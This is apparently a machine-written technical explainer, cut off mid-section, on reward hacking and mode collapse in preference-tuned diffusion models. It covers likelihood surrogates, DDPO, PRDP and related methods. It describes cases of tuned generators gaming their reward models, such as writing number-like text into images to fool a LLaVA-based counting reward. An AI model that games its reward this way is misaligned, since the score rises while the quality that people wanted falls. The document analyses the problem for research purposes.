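# Reward hacking in preference-tuned diffusion models, whose likelihoods cannot be computed

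## Why preference tuning needs a likelihood that diffusion models lack

A diffusion model starts from random noise and turns it into an image, video, sound or text through many small denoising steps. The best-known example is Stable Diffusion, a family of openly released text-to-image generators. Flow models work in nearly the same way. Developers first train such a model on a very large collection of captioned images. Many then tune it on preferences. A separate reward model scores finished images roughly as a human judge would, and developers train the generator further to produce images that score higher. The technique comes from language models, where it is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

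Preference tuning can lead to reward hacking, in which the score goes up while the quality it was meant to measure goes down. Diffusion models add another difficulty, because the formulas of RLHF contain the probability that a model gives to a finished output, and this is impractical to compute for a diffusion model. Every tuning method therefore replaces it with a surrogate. When a tuned model goes wrong, the cause may be the surrogate, the reward model, or the objective that the method was designed to optimise.

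### From noise to image

Training runs in the opposite direction from generation. It starts with a clean image $x_0$, which for a computer is a list of numbers (a 512-by-512 colour picture holds 786,432 of them, though Stable Diffusion compresses the picture first and works on a shorter list). The training program draws Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ of the same size, picks a time $t$ between 0 and 1, and blends the two:

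$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,\epsilon.$$

At $t=0$ the blend is the clean image, and at $t=1$ it is pure noise. Flow models use these mixing weights, but other diffusion models use different ones. A neural network receives the blend, the time and the caption, and predicts the velocity $\epsilon - x_0$, the direction in which the blend moves as $t$ grows. The loss is the squared error of that prediction. Many clean images could have produced the same blend, so the network minimizes the loss by predicting the average velocity over all of them.

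To generate an image, a sampler starts with pure noise at $t=1$. It then repeatedly queries the network and takes a small step towards $t=0$, typically ten to fifty times. An ordinary differential equation (ODE) sampler follows the predicted velocity, so the starting noise determines the whole image. A stochastic differential equation (SDE) sampler corrects each step slightly and adds fresh noise. *Rethinking the Design Space of Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (Choi, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) writes both as one equation with a parameter $a$ that ranges from 0 for the ODE to 1 for the SDE. With a perfect network and infinitely small steps, both samplers would produce the same distribution of images.

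Most users also turn on classifier-free guidance, which runs the network twice per step, with and without the prompt, and amplifies the difference between the two predictions. This improves the images and makes them match the prompt more closely. Choi and colleagues point out that it also doubles the computation needed for sampling, and that guided outputs come from a sharper distribution than the one the network defines without guidance. Outputs can therefore lose variety before any preference tuning begins, and sampling with guidance during training means the model learns from images that don't follow its unguided distribution.

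### The probability of one picture

A single step of an SDE sampler is easy to describe. Given the current noisy image $x_k$, the next one is a draw from a Gaussian whose centre $\mu_\theta(x_k)$ comes from the network and whose width $s_k$ comes from the schedule. Its log-probability is, up to a constant,

$$\log p_\theta(x_{k-1}\mid x_k) = -\frac{\lVert x_{k-1}-\mu_\theta(x_k)\rVert^2}{2s_k^2},$$

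and one call to the network suffices to evaluate it. The trouble starts with the finished image, because many different sequences of noisy images could have ended in the same picture. Its probability density, the marginal likelihood, adds all of them up:

$$p_\theta(x_0)=\int p(x_T)\prod_{k=1}^{T}p_\theta(x_{k-1}\mid x_k)\;dx_1\cdots dx_T.$$

The integral runs over $T$ whole images at once. It has no closed-form solution because a neural network computes every centre $\mu_\theta$, and brute-force sampling does not help because a random path almost never ends near the given image. Ordinary language models avoid this problem because they write one token at a time and output each token's probability, so the probability of a text is the product of these values.

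A diffusion model's likelihood can be estimated under an ODE sampler. Exactly one path leads to each image, so one can run the path backwards to its starting noise and track how much the flow stretches or squeezes the space around it. According to *A Unified Measure-Theoretic View of Diffusion, Score-Based, and Flow Matching Generative Models* (2026), the log-density changes along the path at a rate of minus the divergence of the velocity field. The divergence is a sum with one derivative for every coordinate of the image, too many to evaluate one by one, so researchers estimate it from random projections (Hutchinson's estimator). Lu (2026), a textbook author, covers this procedure under the heading "tractable likelihood computation", which is a fair description when measuring a finished model. Tuning, however, would require repeating the calculation for every sample at every update and differentiating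 through it, which McAllister, Ge and colleagues (2025) call computationally prohibitive in *Flow Matching Policy Gradients*. *Leveraging generative models to assist Monte Carlo sampling* (2026) also notes that the error of the random projections compounds with the error of finite time steps, and that the result is the density of the ODE sampler, which only approximates the density of the SDE sampler.

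### What the tuning objective contains

The reward model usually comes from comparisons. People see two images for one prompt and pick the better one. As Liu, Shao and colleagues (2024), in *Alignment of Diffusion Models*, set out in their survey, the standard Bradley–Terry model takes the probability that image $w$ beats image $l$ to be $\sigma(r(w)-r(l))$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and training fits the scorer $r$ to the recorded choices. Tuning then maximises

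$$\mathbb{E}_{x_0\sim p_\theta}[r(x_0)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta\,\Vert\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

The first term is the average score. The second is the KL divergence, which measures how far the tuned distribution has moved from the reference model $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the generator before tuning. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes this movement.

If the tuned model could take any shape at all, this problem would have an exact solution, and *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives it in a few lines. Fix the prompt, treat the probability of each output as a free variable, and add a multiplier $\lambda$ that keeps the total at 1. Setting the derivative to zero gives

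$$r(x)-\beta\left(\log\frac{p(x)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)}+1\right)+\lambda=0,\qquad\text{hence}\qquad p^*(x)\propto p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}.$$

The ideal tuned model is the old model with every output reweighted by the exponential of its score. Nothing in this result depends on how the generator works inside. Getting there is what takes likelihoods, and $\log p_\theta(x_0)$ turns up in four places:

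- The gradient of the average reward is $\mathbb{E}[(r(x_0)-b)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x_0)]$, with a baseline $b$ that reduces noise. The difference $r-b$ is the advantage. Training raises the log-probability of images with a positive advantage and lowers it for the others.
- Sampling is expensive, so methods reuse a batch of images for several updates and correct for the model's having changed in the meantime with an importance ratio $p_\theta(x_0)/p_{\mathrm{old}}(x_0)$. The popular algorithm PPO also clips this ratio to a narrow band around 1, to stop any single update from going too far.
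- The KL penalty is itself an average of $\log p_\theta(x_0)-\log p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_0)$ over the tuned model's own outputs.
- Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains on the preference pairs. Its loss is $-\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(w)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(w)}-\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(l)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(l)}\big)$, which contains four likelihoods of finished images.

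Only tuning with the reward gradient avoids the need for a likelihood. If the reward model is differentiable, training can backpropagate its gradient through the sampler into the generator.

*Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (Passaro, Lee and colleagues, 2026) sorts the remaining substitutes into two families. Trajectory-based methods add up the log-probabilities of the denoising steps that the sampler took. This works only with an SDE sampler, since the steps of an ODE sampler are Gaussians of zero width. According to *GDSD* (Tang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on diffusion language models, this substitution gives an unbiased gradient of the reward in principle but takes a lot of computation. The substitute for the KL penalty is less exact. Methods in both families usually replace the penalty with a squared difference between the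 tuned and original velocities. For Gaussian steps and suitable weights, this is a path KL, an upper bound on the divergence in the objective. Passaro and colleagues observe that it penalizes the model for changing the path from noise to image even when the finished images stay the same.

The other family replaces the log-likelihood with a lower bound, which has a peculiarity of its own.

### A bound that works in one direction

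The noising process is known exactly, and that gives a handle on the integral. Write $q(x_{1:T}\mid x_0)$ for the probability that noising the picture $x_0$ produces a particular sequence of noisy images. Then

$$\log p_\theta(x_0)=\log\,\mathbb{E}_{q}\!\left[\frac{p_\theta(x_{0:T})}{q(x_{1:T}\mid x_0)}\right]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{q}\!\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(x_{0:T})}{q(x_{1:T}\mid x_0)}\right]=\mathrm{ELBO}_\theta(x_0).$$

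The inequality holds because the logarithm of an average is never below the average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality). The right-hand side is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) identifies the gap between the two sides as an inference error. For a diffusion model, this error is the mismatch between the actual distribution of noising paths from $x_0$ and the model's posterior distribution over the paths that could have produced $x_0$.

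The bound is attractive because it takes little compute to estimate. For a diffusion model it equals, up to a constant, the negative of a weighted denoising error, which can be estimated by adding noise to the finished image, measuring the network's prediction error, and averaging over a few draws. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020), which made diffusion competitive for images, used a weighted version of the same bound as its training objective. A tuning method that uses the bound can discard the intermediate images and work with any sampler. However, how closely the weighted error tracks the true log-likelihood depends on the weights. Choi and colleagues compare several common choices, and for some of them the link is looser than the name ELBO suggests.

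The bound can be written as $\mathrm{ELBO}=\log p-D$, where the gap $D$ is never negative. If a picture has a log-likelihood of −100 and a gap of 5, its ELBO is −105. If training raises the ELBO to −98, the log-likelihood must have risen to at least −98. A smaller rise, to −102, doesn't guarantee that the log-likelihood rose, since the gap may have shrunk instead. Once the gap is zero, any further rise in the ELBO has to come from the likelihood. Lowering the ELBO, however, never guarantees a lower likelihood. For example, training can lower the ELBO from −105 to −110 by widening the gap to 10, without changing the picture's probability.

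Preference tuning constantly tries to make some samples less likely. Advantages are scores relative to an average, so many samples in a typical batch have negative ones. For diffusion language models, *SPG* (Wang, Rashidinejad and colleagues, 2025) points out that minimising the bound on a bad sample does not guarantee that the sample becomes less likely. *DiPOD* (Jiang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a form of cheating in which the update damages the model's fit as a diffusion model and leaves the bad output in place. *GenPO++* (2026) gives the limiting case, an update that changes only the gap between the bound and the likelihood and leaves the likelihood locally unchanged.

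The importance ratio has the same flaw. McAllister and colleagues, who proposed the ELBO-based ratio for flow models, showed that it equals the true ratio multiplied by $e^{D_{\mathrm{old}}-D_{\mathrm{new}}}$. They argued that raising it helps in two ways, by making the sample more likely and by tightening the bound. This argument applies only to good samples. If a bad sample's gap $D$ grows by 0.5 while its likelihood stays the same, the computed ratio falls to $e^{-0.5}$, about 0.61. That is below PPO's usual clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2, so the algorithm stops suppressing the sample even though its probability has not changed.

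How often this happens depends on how tight the bound is. Jiang and colleagues show that if the bound is tight, the gap is at its minimum and has zero gradient, so the first updates after pretraining point in the right direction. Later updates drift as tuning loosens the bound. To prevent this, they add a term that keeps raising the ELBO on the model's own samples, while Wang and colleagues penalise bad samples through an upper bound on the likelihood. Both changes improved results. Wang and colleagues' method raised accuracy by 27 percent on Sudoku puzzles and by 3.6 percent on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K. Both groups tested language models, and Jiang and colleagues also tested simulated robots. Their results make the mechanism credible for image models, but neither group measured it there.

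### Hacking, collapse and runs that simply break

The literature uses several terms for a tuned model that has gotten worse, and they refer to different events. In reward hacking, the trained reward rises while a held-out score, a measure of quality not used in training, falls. Over-optimization is the part of training after higher reward stops meaning better output. A run can over-optimize mildly for a long time before anyone would call the result hacked.

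Mode collapse is a loss of variety. The tuned model produces nearly identical pictures for a prompt regardless of the starting noise, or it renders every prompt in the same style. Each picture may still be excellent, in which case a held-out score computed on one picture at a time will keep rising. Only a measure that compares several outputs can detect mode collapse.

Training instability is a separate problem, in which the trained reward becomes erratic or crashes. Jiang and colleagues plot a run in which an ELBO-based method first improves a language model on GSM8K and then becomes unstable. Tang and colleagues trace the "training collapse" of similar methods to biased importance ratios. A crashed run has not exploited the reward, though the word "collapse" can suggest otherwise. The distinction matters for diagnosis because a bad surrogate can cause a crash directly, whereas in reward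 hacking the trained reward rises as intended.

### Three possible culprits

The most obvious culprit is the reward model. The field relies on a small set of scorers, and their names recur constantly:

- ImageReward is a model of image and text together, trained on comparisons by human annotators.
- PickScore adapts CLIP, a network that places images and captions in a shared space, to the choices that users of a public image-generation site made between pairs.
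- HPS, usually in its second version HPSv2, is another adaptation of CLIP, fitted to a larger collection of human choices.
- The aesthetic score comes from a small predictor of how highly people rate a picture's looks, and it ignores the prompt.
- The CLIP score measures how close an image lies to its caption, without any preference data.
- VQA scores put a question about the picture to a model that answers questions about images.
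- SciScore rates scientific correctness.

Each reward model measures something narrower than "a good picture", and optimising for one can lead to reward hacking even without reinforcement learning. In *MIRO*, Dufour, Degeorge and colleagues (2026) labelled their training images with reward scores, gave the scores to the generator as an extra input, and steered towards the top value at generation time. A model given only the aesthetic score reached 6.65 on that score, against 5.18 for a baseline without reward inputs. But its ImageReward score dropped from 0.52 to zero, and it fell from 52 to 33 on GenEval, a benchmark that checks whether the objects, counts, colours and positions in a prompt appear in the picture. The procedure uses no importance ratio or KL penalty, so an exact likelihood would not have prevented this reward hacking.

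The objective is a less obvious cause, as a small calculation shows. Suppose a prompt has two natural renderings, photograph and watercolour, and the reference model produces each half of the time. The reward model gives photographs 0.80 and watercolours 0.70, and people do like the photographs slightly better. At the ideal optimum, the odds of a photograph are $e^{0.1/\beta}$ to one. When $\beta=0.1$, the odds are 2.7 to one, and photographs make up 73% of the samples. When $\beta=0.02$, the odds are 148 to one, and photographs make up over 99%.

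If a user requests eight pictures, the chance that all eight have the same style is under 1% with the reference model, about 8% at $\beta=0.1$, and about 95% at $\beta=0.02$. The average reward rises only from 0.75 to 0.773 to 0.799. Nearly all the variety is lost for a gain of about 0.05, even with a perfect reward model and no surrogate. A method with exact likelihoods would also lose it, and would match this result more closely the more exactly it optimised the objective.

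*Beyond the Dirac Delta* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that, in general, the optimum shrinks to the single highest-scoring output as $\beta$ goes to zero, so imperfect rewards cannot fully explain lost diversity. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that KL regularisation prevents mode collapse, because for any $\beta$ above zero the optimum keeps some probability on everything the reference model can produce. Both are correct, since that probability can be very small. At $\beta=0.02$, watercolours survive at a rate of one in 149, which satisfies the theorem but is too low for someone who wants a watercolour.

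The same $\beta$ may have very different effects in two papers, because only the quotient $r/\beta$ enters the optimum and rewards come in different units. In the scores that Dufour and colleagues report, the large generator FLUX-dev beats the older Stable Diffusion 1.5 by 0.95 on ImageReward and by 0.016 on PickScore. At $\beta=0.1$, the ImageReward margin would shift the relative odds of two pictures by a factor of about 13,000, and the PickScore margin would shift them by a factor of 1.17. Many methods also divide each advantage by the spread of scores within its batch, which changes the effective $\beta$. In the two-style example the spread starts at 0.05, so dividing by it makes $\beta$ act as if it were twenty times smaller.

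The ideal optimum is also a limited explanation. If both styles scored 0.75, it would keep them in equal proportion for any positive $\beta$. Yet *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that trained policies often settle on a few solutions even where others earn equal or nearly equal reward. Liu and colleagues suggest a reason in the optimisation. The KL penalty acts only through samples from the current model, so once watercolours stop appearing in the batches, no gradient remains to bring them back. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives another reason, for language models that cannot represent the ideal optimum exactly. At small $\beta$, any advantage in reward outweighs closeness to the original model, so a narrow policy can be favoured for its reward alone. An exact likelihood would fix neither problem, so both are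 faults of the objective and its optimiser rather than of the surrogate.

Finally, the surrogate can do harm in the ways already described, through a penalty that measures the wrong divergence, a bound that falls while the likelihood stays the same, or a ratio that indicates a change that did not happen. It is hard to tell from a single run how much the surrogate contributed. Suppose the two-style model, tuned at $\beta=0.1$, ended up producing 99% photographs. The objective accounts for 73%, and the other 26 percentage points might come from the surrogate, the vanishing gradient or rescaled advantages. Separating these causes requires either an experiment that changes the likelihood estimate while keeping the reward and the penalty fixed, or a generator whose likelihood can be computed exactly.

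## DDPO: treating each denoising step as an action

Trajectory-based preference tuning dates to 2023, when Black, Janner and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion v1.4 on several rewards in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, denoising diffusion policy optimization (DDPO), uses only the exact probabilities of single denoising steps, so it does not estimate the likelihood of a finished image. The derivation follows earlier work by Fan and Lee, who used policy gradients to make a diffusion model match its training data more closely.

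### Fifty decisions and one reward

Reinforcement learning usually describes a task as a Markov decision process. An agent observes a state, chooses an action according to a policy, collects a reward and moves on to the next state. DDPO maps image generation onto this scheme as follows:

- The state is the prompt, the step number $t$ and the current noisy image $x_t$.
- The action is the next, slightly cleaner image $x_{t-1}$.
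- The policy is the sampler's own Gaussian, $p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)$.
- The reward is $r(x_0)$ after the last step and zero after all the others.

The total reward along a path equals the score of the finished image, so maximising one maximises the other. To get the gradient, write the average score as an integral over whole paths and use $\nabla p = p\,\nabla\log p$:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[r(x_0)]=\mathbb{E}\big[r(x_0)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x_{0:T})\big]=\mathbb{E}\Big[r(x_0)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)\Big].$$

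The second equality holds because a path's log-probability is a sum over steps, and the starting noise does not depend on the network. Each term moves the centre of one step's Gaussian towards the image the sampler drew at that step, in proportion to the final score.

This looks like a way around the missing likelihood, and in expectation it loses nothing. The exact policy gradient contains $\nabla\log p_\theta(x_0)$, which can be rewritten as

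$$\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x_0)=\int\frac{p_\theta(x_{0:T})}{p_\theta(x_0)}\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x_{0:T})\,dx_{1:T}=\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x_{0:T})\,\big|\,x_0\big].$$

The fraction is the probability of a path given that it ended in $x_0$. The gradient of $\log p_\theta(x_0)$ is therefore the average of the path gradient over all paths that end in $x_0$. DDPO uses only the path the sampler took, which gives an unbiased estimate of that average. The estimate stays unbiased when multiplied by the reward, because the reward depends only on $x_0$. The identity gives the gradient of $\log p_\theta(x_0)$ but not its value, so it does not supply a KL penalty on finished images, and DDPO has no KL penalty of any kind.

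The path gradient has higher variance than the exact gradient. In a toy model whose "images" are single numbers, the sampler starts from a standard Gaussian and takes $T=50$ steps, each of which adds $\theta$ plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation $s$. The finished number is also Gaussian, so both gradients can be worked out by hand. The exact gradient has variance $T^2/(1+Ts^2)$, and the path gradient has variance $T/s^2$. At $s=0.1$ these are about 1,667 and 5,000, a factor of three. At $s=0.02$ the factor is 51, and it grows without limit as the sampler approaches a deterministic one.

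Black and colleagues reduce the variance by normalising rewards. They subtract each prompt's running mean reward and divide by its running standard deviation, which gives the advantage $A$.

### Where approximation does enter

The basic gradient is valid only for images drawn from the current model, so it allows one update per batch. The version that worked best reuses each batch. With the step ratio $\rho_t=p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)/p_{\mathrm{old}}(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)$, it maximises the clipped objective of PPO:

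$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{old}}\Big[\sum_{t}\min\big(\rho_t A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)\Big].$$

In each round, Black and colleagues generated 256 images and made four updates. They needed a very narrow band, with $\varepsilon=0.0001$, where PPO typically uses 0.2. This version is no longer exact, for several reasons:

- A whole path comes from the old model, so a full correction would multiply the ratios of all 50 steps. DDPO weights each step by its own ratio alone. The two agree at the first update and drift apart as the model changes.
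- Clipping removes the gradient of any step whose ratio has already left the band in the direction the advantage favours.
- The gradient is exact for one particular sampler with 50 steps. It says nothing exact about the continuous process behind that sampler, or about a different sampler that a user might choose later.
- Dividing by each prompt's standard deviation changes how much each prompt counts, which alters the objective slightly.

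Classifier-free guidance could also have introduced error. Black and colleagues fixed the guidance weight at 5 and trained the guided prediction, so they updated the same policy that had generated the images. In a test with a simpler algorithm, the model got worse after the first round when they did not train the guided prediction.

These approximations seem to matter little for how well DDPO raises a reward. The basic version, which makes one update per batch and doesn't reuse samples, did only slightly worse than the clipped version with the same number of reward queries. Black and colleagues attribute the difference to the clipped version's larger number of updates.

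### The alternative that trains on finished images

Black and colleagues compared DDPO with reward-weighted regression (RWR), which keeps the ordinary diffusion training loss. RWR generates images, weights each by the exponential of its reward, and trains the model to denoise them. A simpler variant keeps only the images above a reward threshold. RWR treats the whole image as a single action in a decision process.

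For a model with exact likelihoods, this weighting approximately maximises the reward under a limit on the KL divergence. The denoising loss only bounds the likelihood, so Black and colleagues conclude that RWR for diffusion models "is not theoretically justified" and optimises the reward "very approximately". In a blog post on the work, *Training diffusion models with reinforcement learning*, Black (2023) writes that two levels of approximation, one in the algorithm and one in the loss, together hurt performance significantly.

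DDPO reached higher rewards than RWR on all three tasks in the main comparison, but this does not show that RWR did worse because it relied on the bound. RWR drew 10,000 images per round and made 400 updates on them, so its data was much staler than DDPO's. Black and colleagues tested whether this explained the gap by sampling more often. That helped up to a point and then hurt, and RWR never matched DDPO. RWR's weights are also never negative, so it can only imitate good images and cannot push down the likelihood of bad ones. For the same reason, it avoids the one-way problem of the ELBO, which arises when training lowers the bound. An experiment that changed only the likelihood estimate did not appear until 2026.

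### What Stable Diffusion learned to draw

The first two rewards favored small and large files, respectively, after JPEG compression. All images were 512 by 512 pixels, and the prompts were the names of 398 animals. For small files, the tuned model removed backgrounds and smoothed what was left. For large files, it added sharp edges and high-frequency noise, and with enough training only noise remained.

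The third reward was the LAION aesthetic predictor, a linear model on top of CLIP trained on 176,000 human ratings. Most of the highest-rated images in its training data were artworks. When prompted with 45 common animals, the diffusion model shifted during tuning from naturalistic pictures to drawings, and Black describes the typical result as a minimalist black-and-white line drawing. According to a footnote in the blog post, the team's copy of the scorer was "not exactly… correct" because of a problem with number formats and the CLIP encoder, so a software error may account for part of the shift to line drawings.

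The best-known exploit involved a reward based on LLaVA, a vision-language model that answers questions about images. LLaVA described each picture, and the reward measured how closely the description matched the prompt. This worked well for prompts such as "a dolphin riding a bike", which the original model never drew successfully, although the pictures became cartoonish during training. For prompts of the form "n animals", DDPO trained the model to write text resembling the number into the picture, which was easier than drawing the right number of animals. One image has the words "sixx ttutttas" above eight turtles.

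Better likelihoods would not have prevented any of this. Numbers written in the images raised LLaVA's score whether or not the count was right, so a perfect optimiser would have produced them too. This was a flaw in the reward model. The file-size rewards failed for a different reason. File size is measured exactly, but the pictures lost their content because the objective contained no term for keeping it.

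Black and colleagues report that every task ended in over-optimization if training went on long enough. They left the problem for future work, calling it an important area. For their sample images, they hand-picked the last checkpoint before the model deteriorated. They made one early measurement with a held-out score in a side experiment, where they trained on ImageReward with four prompts and tracked the aesthetic score. That score fell for "four wolves in the park" within 25,000 reward queries. They called the over-optimization neither severe nor unreasonably fast.

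### A longer run, with and without a penalty

Deng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PRDP*, pushed DDPO's optimization of the aesthetic score further, training on the same 45 animal names for 250 epochs of 512 images each, about 128,000 reward queries. The model ended up producing similar images regardless of which animal the prompt named. The aesthetic predictor takes only the image as input, so a mismatch with the prompt doesn't lower the reward.

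Their own method, PRDP, samples two images $a$ and $b$ for a prompt and trains the model by regression to satisfy

$$\log\frac{p_\theta(\mathrm{path}_a)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(\mathrm{path}_a)}-\log\frac{p_\theta(\mathrm{path}_b)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(\mathrm{path}_b)}=\frac{r(a)-r(b)}{\beta}.$$

This is the condition for the best trade-off between reward and a path KL of weight $\beta$. With $\beta=10$, PRDP raised the aesthetic score well above the original model's and still drew the right animals. With $\beta=0.1$, it failed in the same way as DDPO, with an even higher reward. The held-out scores, HPSv2 and PickScore, rose as $\beta$ increased.

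Comparing DDPO with PRDP by itself reveals little about the cause of the hacking, since only PRDP had a penalty. Comparing the two values of $\beta$ is more useful, because both runs used the same path likelihoods and the same reward, and only the weak penalty led to hacking. This suggests that the cause was the objective, together with a reward that ignores the prompt.

The choice of reward also matters. In a shorter run of 100 epochs, Deng and colleagues trained on HPSv2, which takes the prompt into account. DDPO without a penalty improved the images and raised HPSv2 from 0.286 to 0.340. PRDP reached 0.347 with $\beta$ at 0.00003.

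Deng and colleagues also found a failure that does come from DDPO's variance, though it is a training collapse rather than reward hacking. With more than 100,000 prompts, DDPO saw each prompt about five times, too few to estimate a mean reward for each prompt, so it normalised rewards across all prompts together. It produced irrelevant images or plain noise, and HPSv2 on the training prompts fell from 0.269 to 0.246. Even with 45 prompts, DDPO became unstable when per-prompt normalisation was switched off.

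### Does repeating the reward cause hacking?

DDPO multiplies the gradient of every step by the same final score. *Explore or Converge?* (Yan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) argues that reward hacking is "fundamentally rooted" in this repetition, because it lets the model find shortcuts that increase the accumulated reward without improving the picture. *PAST* (2026) makes a related argument about sparse final rewards. It proposes extra rewards during denoising and supports the proposal with sample images.

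DDPO uses a fixed number of denoising steps. If each of 50 steps receives the final score as its reward, the accumulated reward is 50 times that score, so whatever maximises one maximises the other. The argument about accumulated reward therefore cannot be right as stated for DDPO. Repeating the score at every step follows from the derivation of the exact gradient and is not a substitute for missing rewards. Dropping it from some steps would introduce a bias.

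There is a real problem nearby, which reinforcement learning calls credit assignment. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) proves, for language models, that a reward given only for the complete answer assigns the same credit to every token, so one answer cannot show which tokens were responsible. Averaging over many samples does show it. In DDPO, the term for step $t$ averages to

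$$\mathbb{E}\big[Q_t(x_t,x_{t-1})\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)\big],$$

where $Q_t$ is the expected final score once that step has been taken. If the choice made at that step has no influence on the score, $Q_t$ is the same for every choice and the term averages to zero. An irrelevant step adds noise to the gradient but no false incentive. *DACA-GRPO* (2026), on diffusion language models, keeps the two issues apart in the same way and lists missing credit assignment and biased likelihood estimates as separate weaknesses.

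Noise could still make hacking worse. A noisier gradient needs more updates for the same gain in reward, and each update also changes the model in ways that the reward does not measure. DDPO has no penalty to limit this drift. Held-out scores could then be lower at the same reward, even if the gradient is unbiased. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026), a survey, also attributes the benefit of finer credit assignment to lower variance. It cites a tree-structured method that trained 2.4 times faster with no loss of alignment quality.

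Yan and colleagues measured held-out scores at a matched reward, which is the right comparison. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion v1.5 with several methods until the aesthetic score was close to 6.0. At that point, DDPO had an ImageReward of 0.897 and their method, SGPO, had 0.998. On LPIPS, a perceptual distance used here to measure variety, DDPO scored 0.601, SGPO 0.653 and the original model 0.646.

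But SGPO changes much more than the repetition. It divides denoising into three stages. The early stage rewards distance from the starting noise, and the middle stage uses the final score plus a bonus for exploration. The late stage rewards closeness to the original model's output for the same prompt, which amounts to a penalty on drift.

An ablation with PickScore as the training reward also suggests that the stages are not the main source of SGPO's improvement over DDPO. DDPO had a held-out aesthetic score of 5.310. SGPO's middle-stage reward alone raised this to 5.732, and a variant with the same exploration reward at every stage scored 5.674. SGPO with all three stages scored 5.808.

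Yan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), an overlapping group, reported a cleaner test a few months earlier in *Do Less, Achieve More*. They keep the final score as the only reward but skip the early and late steps during training. Their method, AdaScope, trains on average from about step 5 to step 32. At an aesthetic score of 7, it raised DDPO's LPIPS from 0.581 to 0.672 and its ImageReward from 0.97 to 1.03. They also added AdaScope to three other methods, and LPIPS rose in every case. Other scores were mixed; with D3PO, for example, ImageReward fell from 0.89 to 0.76.

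AdaScope still repeats the final score at every step it trains, and omitting steps biases its gradient. Lower variance therefore better explains how it reduces hacking than the removal of bias or repetition would. Dividing the reported training times by the time per batch gives about 162 batches for DDPO to reach the target and about 117 for AdaScope. The paper's diagnosis is also milder than the later one. It attributes hacking essentially to reward functions that fail to capture human preferences, a problem made worse by repeating the reward.

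Skipping early steps in training may also protect variety more directly. In *Avoiding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models Fine-Tuned with Reinforcement Learning*, Barceló, Alcázar and Tobar (2024) generated images using a DDPO-tuned model for the early steps and the original model for the rest. Most of tuning's effect on the final image came from the early, noisy steps, which set a picture's overall layout. A method that doesn't train those steps has less opportunity to give every picture the same layout.

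Barceló and colleagues built hierarchical reward fine-tuning (HRF) on this idea. It adds noise to a clean image up to a chosen step and trains only on the denoising steps from there to the end, all of which receive the same final reward. A second version, HRF-D, chooses the starting step automatically. They tested both on a small model that generates faces without prompts. The table gives the trained reward and the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct kinds of image a sample contains.

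| Training reward | Measure | Original | DDPO | HRF | HRF-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic score | Reward | 5.11 | 5.55 | 5.18 | 5.41 |
| | Vendi score | 10.34 | 4.55 | 9.89 | 9.59 |
| Small file | File size | 17.26 | 5.30 | 8.40 | 5.20 |
| | Vendi score | 10.34 | 13.04 | 11.92 | 12.80 |
| Large file | File size | 17.26 | 21.59 | 23.81 | 38.77 |
| | Vendi score | 10.34 | 8.63 | 9.84 | 10.30 |

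On the aesthetic task, HRF kept its variety but hardly improved the reward, so its success is partly an illusion. HRF-D is more convincing because it achieved about two thirds of DDPO's gain with twice the Vendi score, although it also used a higher learning rate. DDPO repeats the final reward in all three tasks, yet its variety fell by more than half for the aesthetic score and rose for small files, so whether the model collapses evidently depends on which images the reward favours.

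Treating denoising steps differently does not guarantee protection against hacking either. *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models* (2024) introduced TDPO, a method designed specifically to counter over-optimization, with a critic that follows the denoising steps in time. In both 2026 papers' comparisons at matched reward, TDPO produced the least varied images of any method, with an LPIPS of 0.412 at an aesthetic score of 7.

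Researchers disagree about whether DDPO weights denoising steps too equally or too unequally. *PCPO* (2025) argues that the weights are too unequal because of the sampler's formulas, and changes the noise schedule to make them uniform. *ReCAST* (2026) keeps the total weight of every step equal but lets the mix of several rewards vary from step to step.

One could test how much of the effect comes from variance by training DDPO with the same reward and much larger batches, then comparing held-out scores at equal reward. Larger batches reduce noise but not bias, so the hacking should remain if the repeated reward biases training. Neither of the two 2026 papers reports such a run.

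## DPOK: penalising drift through a bound on the KL divergence

DDPO had no penalty for drifting away from the original model. Around the same time, *DPOK* (Fan, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) tuned Stable Diffusion with the same kind of policy gradient and added a KL penalty. Ideally, the penalty would be the KL divergence between the tuned and original models' distributions of finished images, but this depends on likelihoods that cannot be computed, so DPOK penalises an upper bound on it instead.

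### From finished images to denoising steps

The bound adds up how much the two models disagree at each denoising step, along the paths that the tuned model takes:

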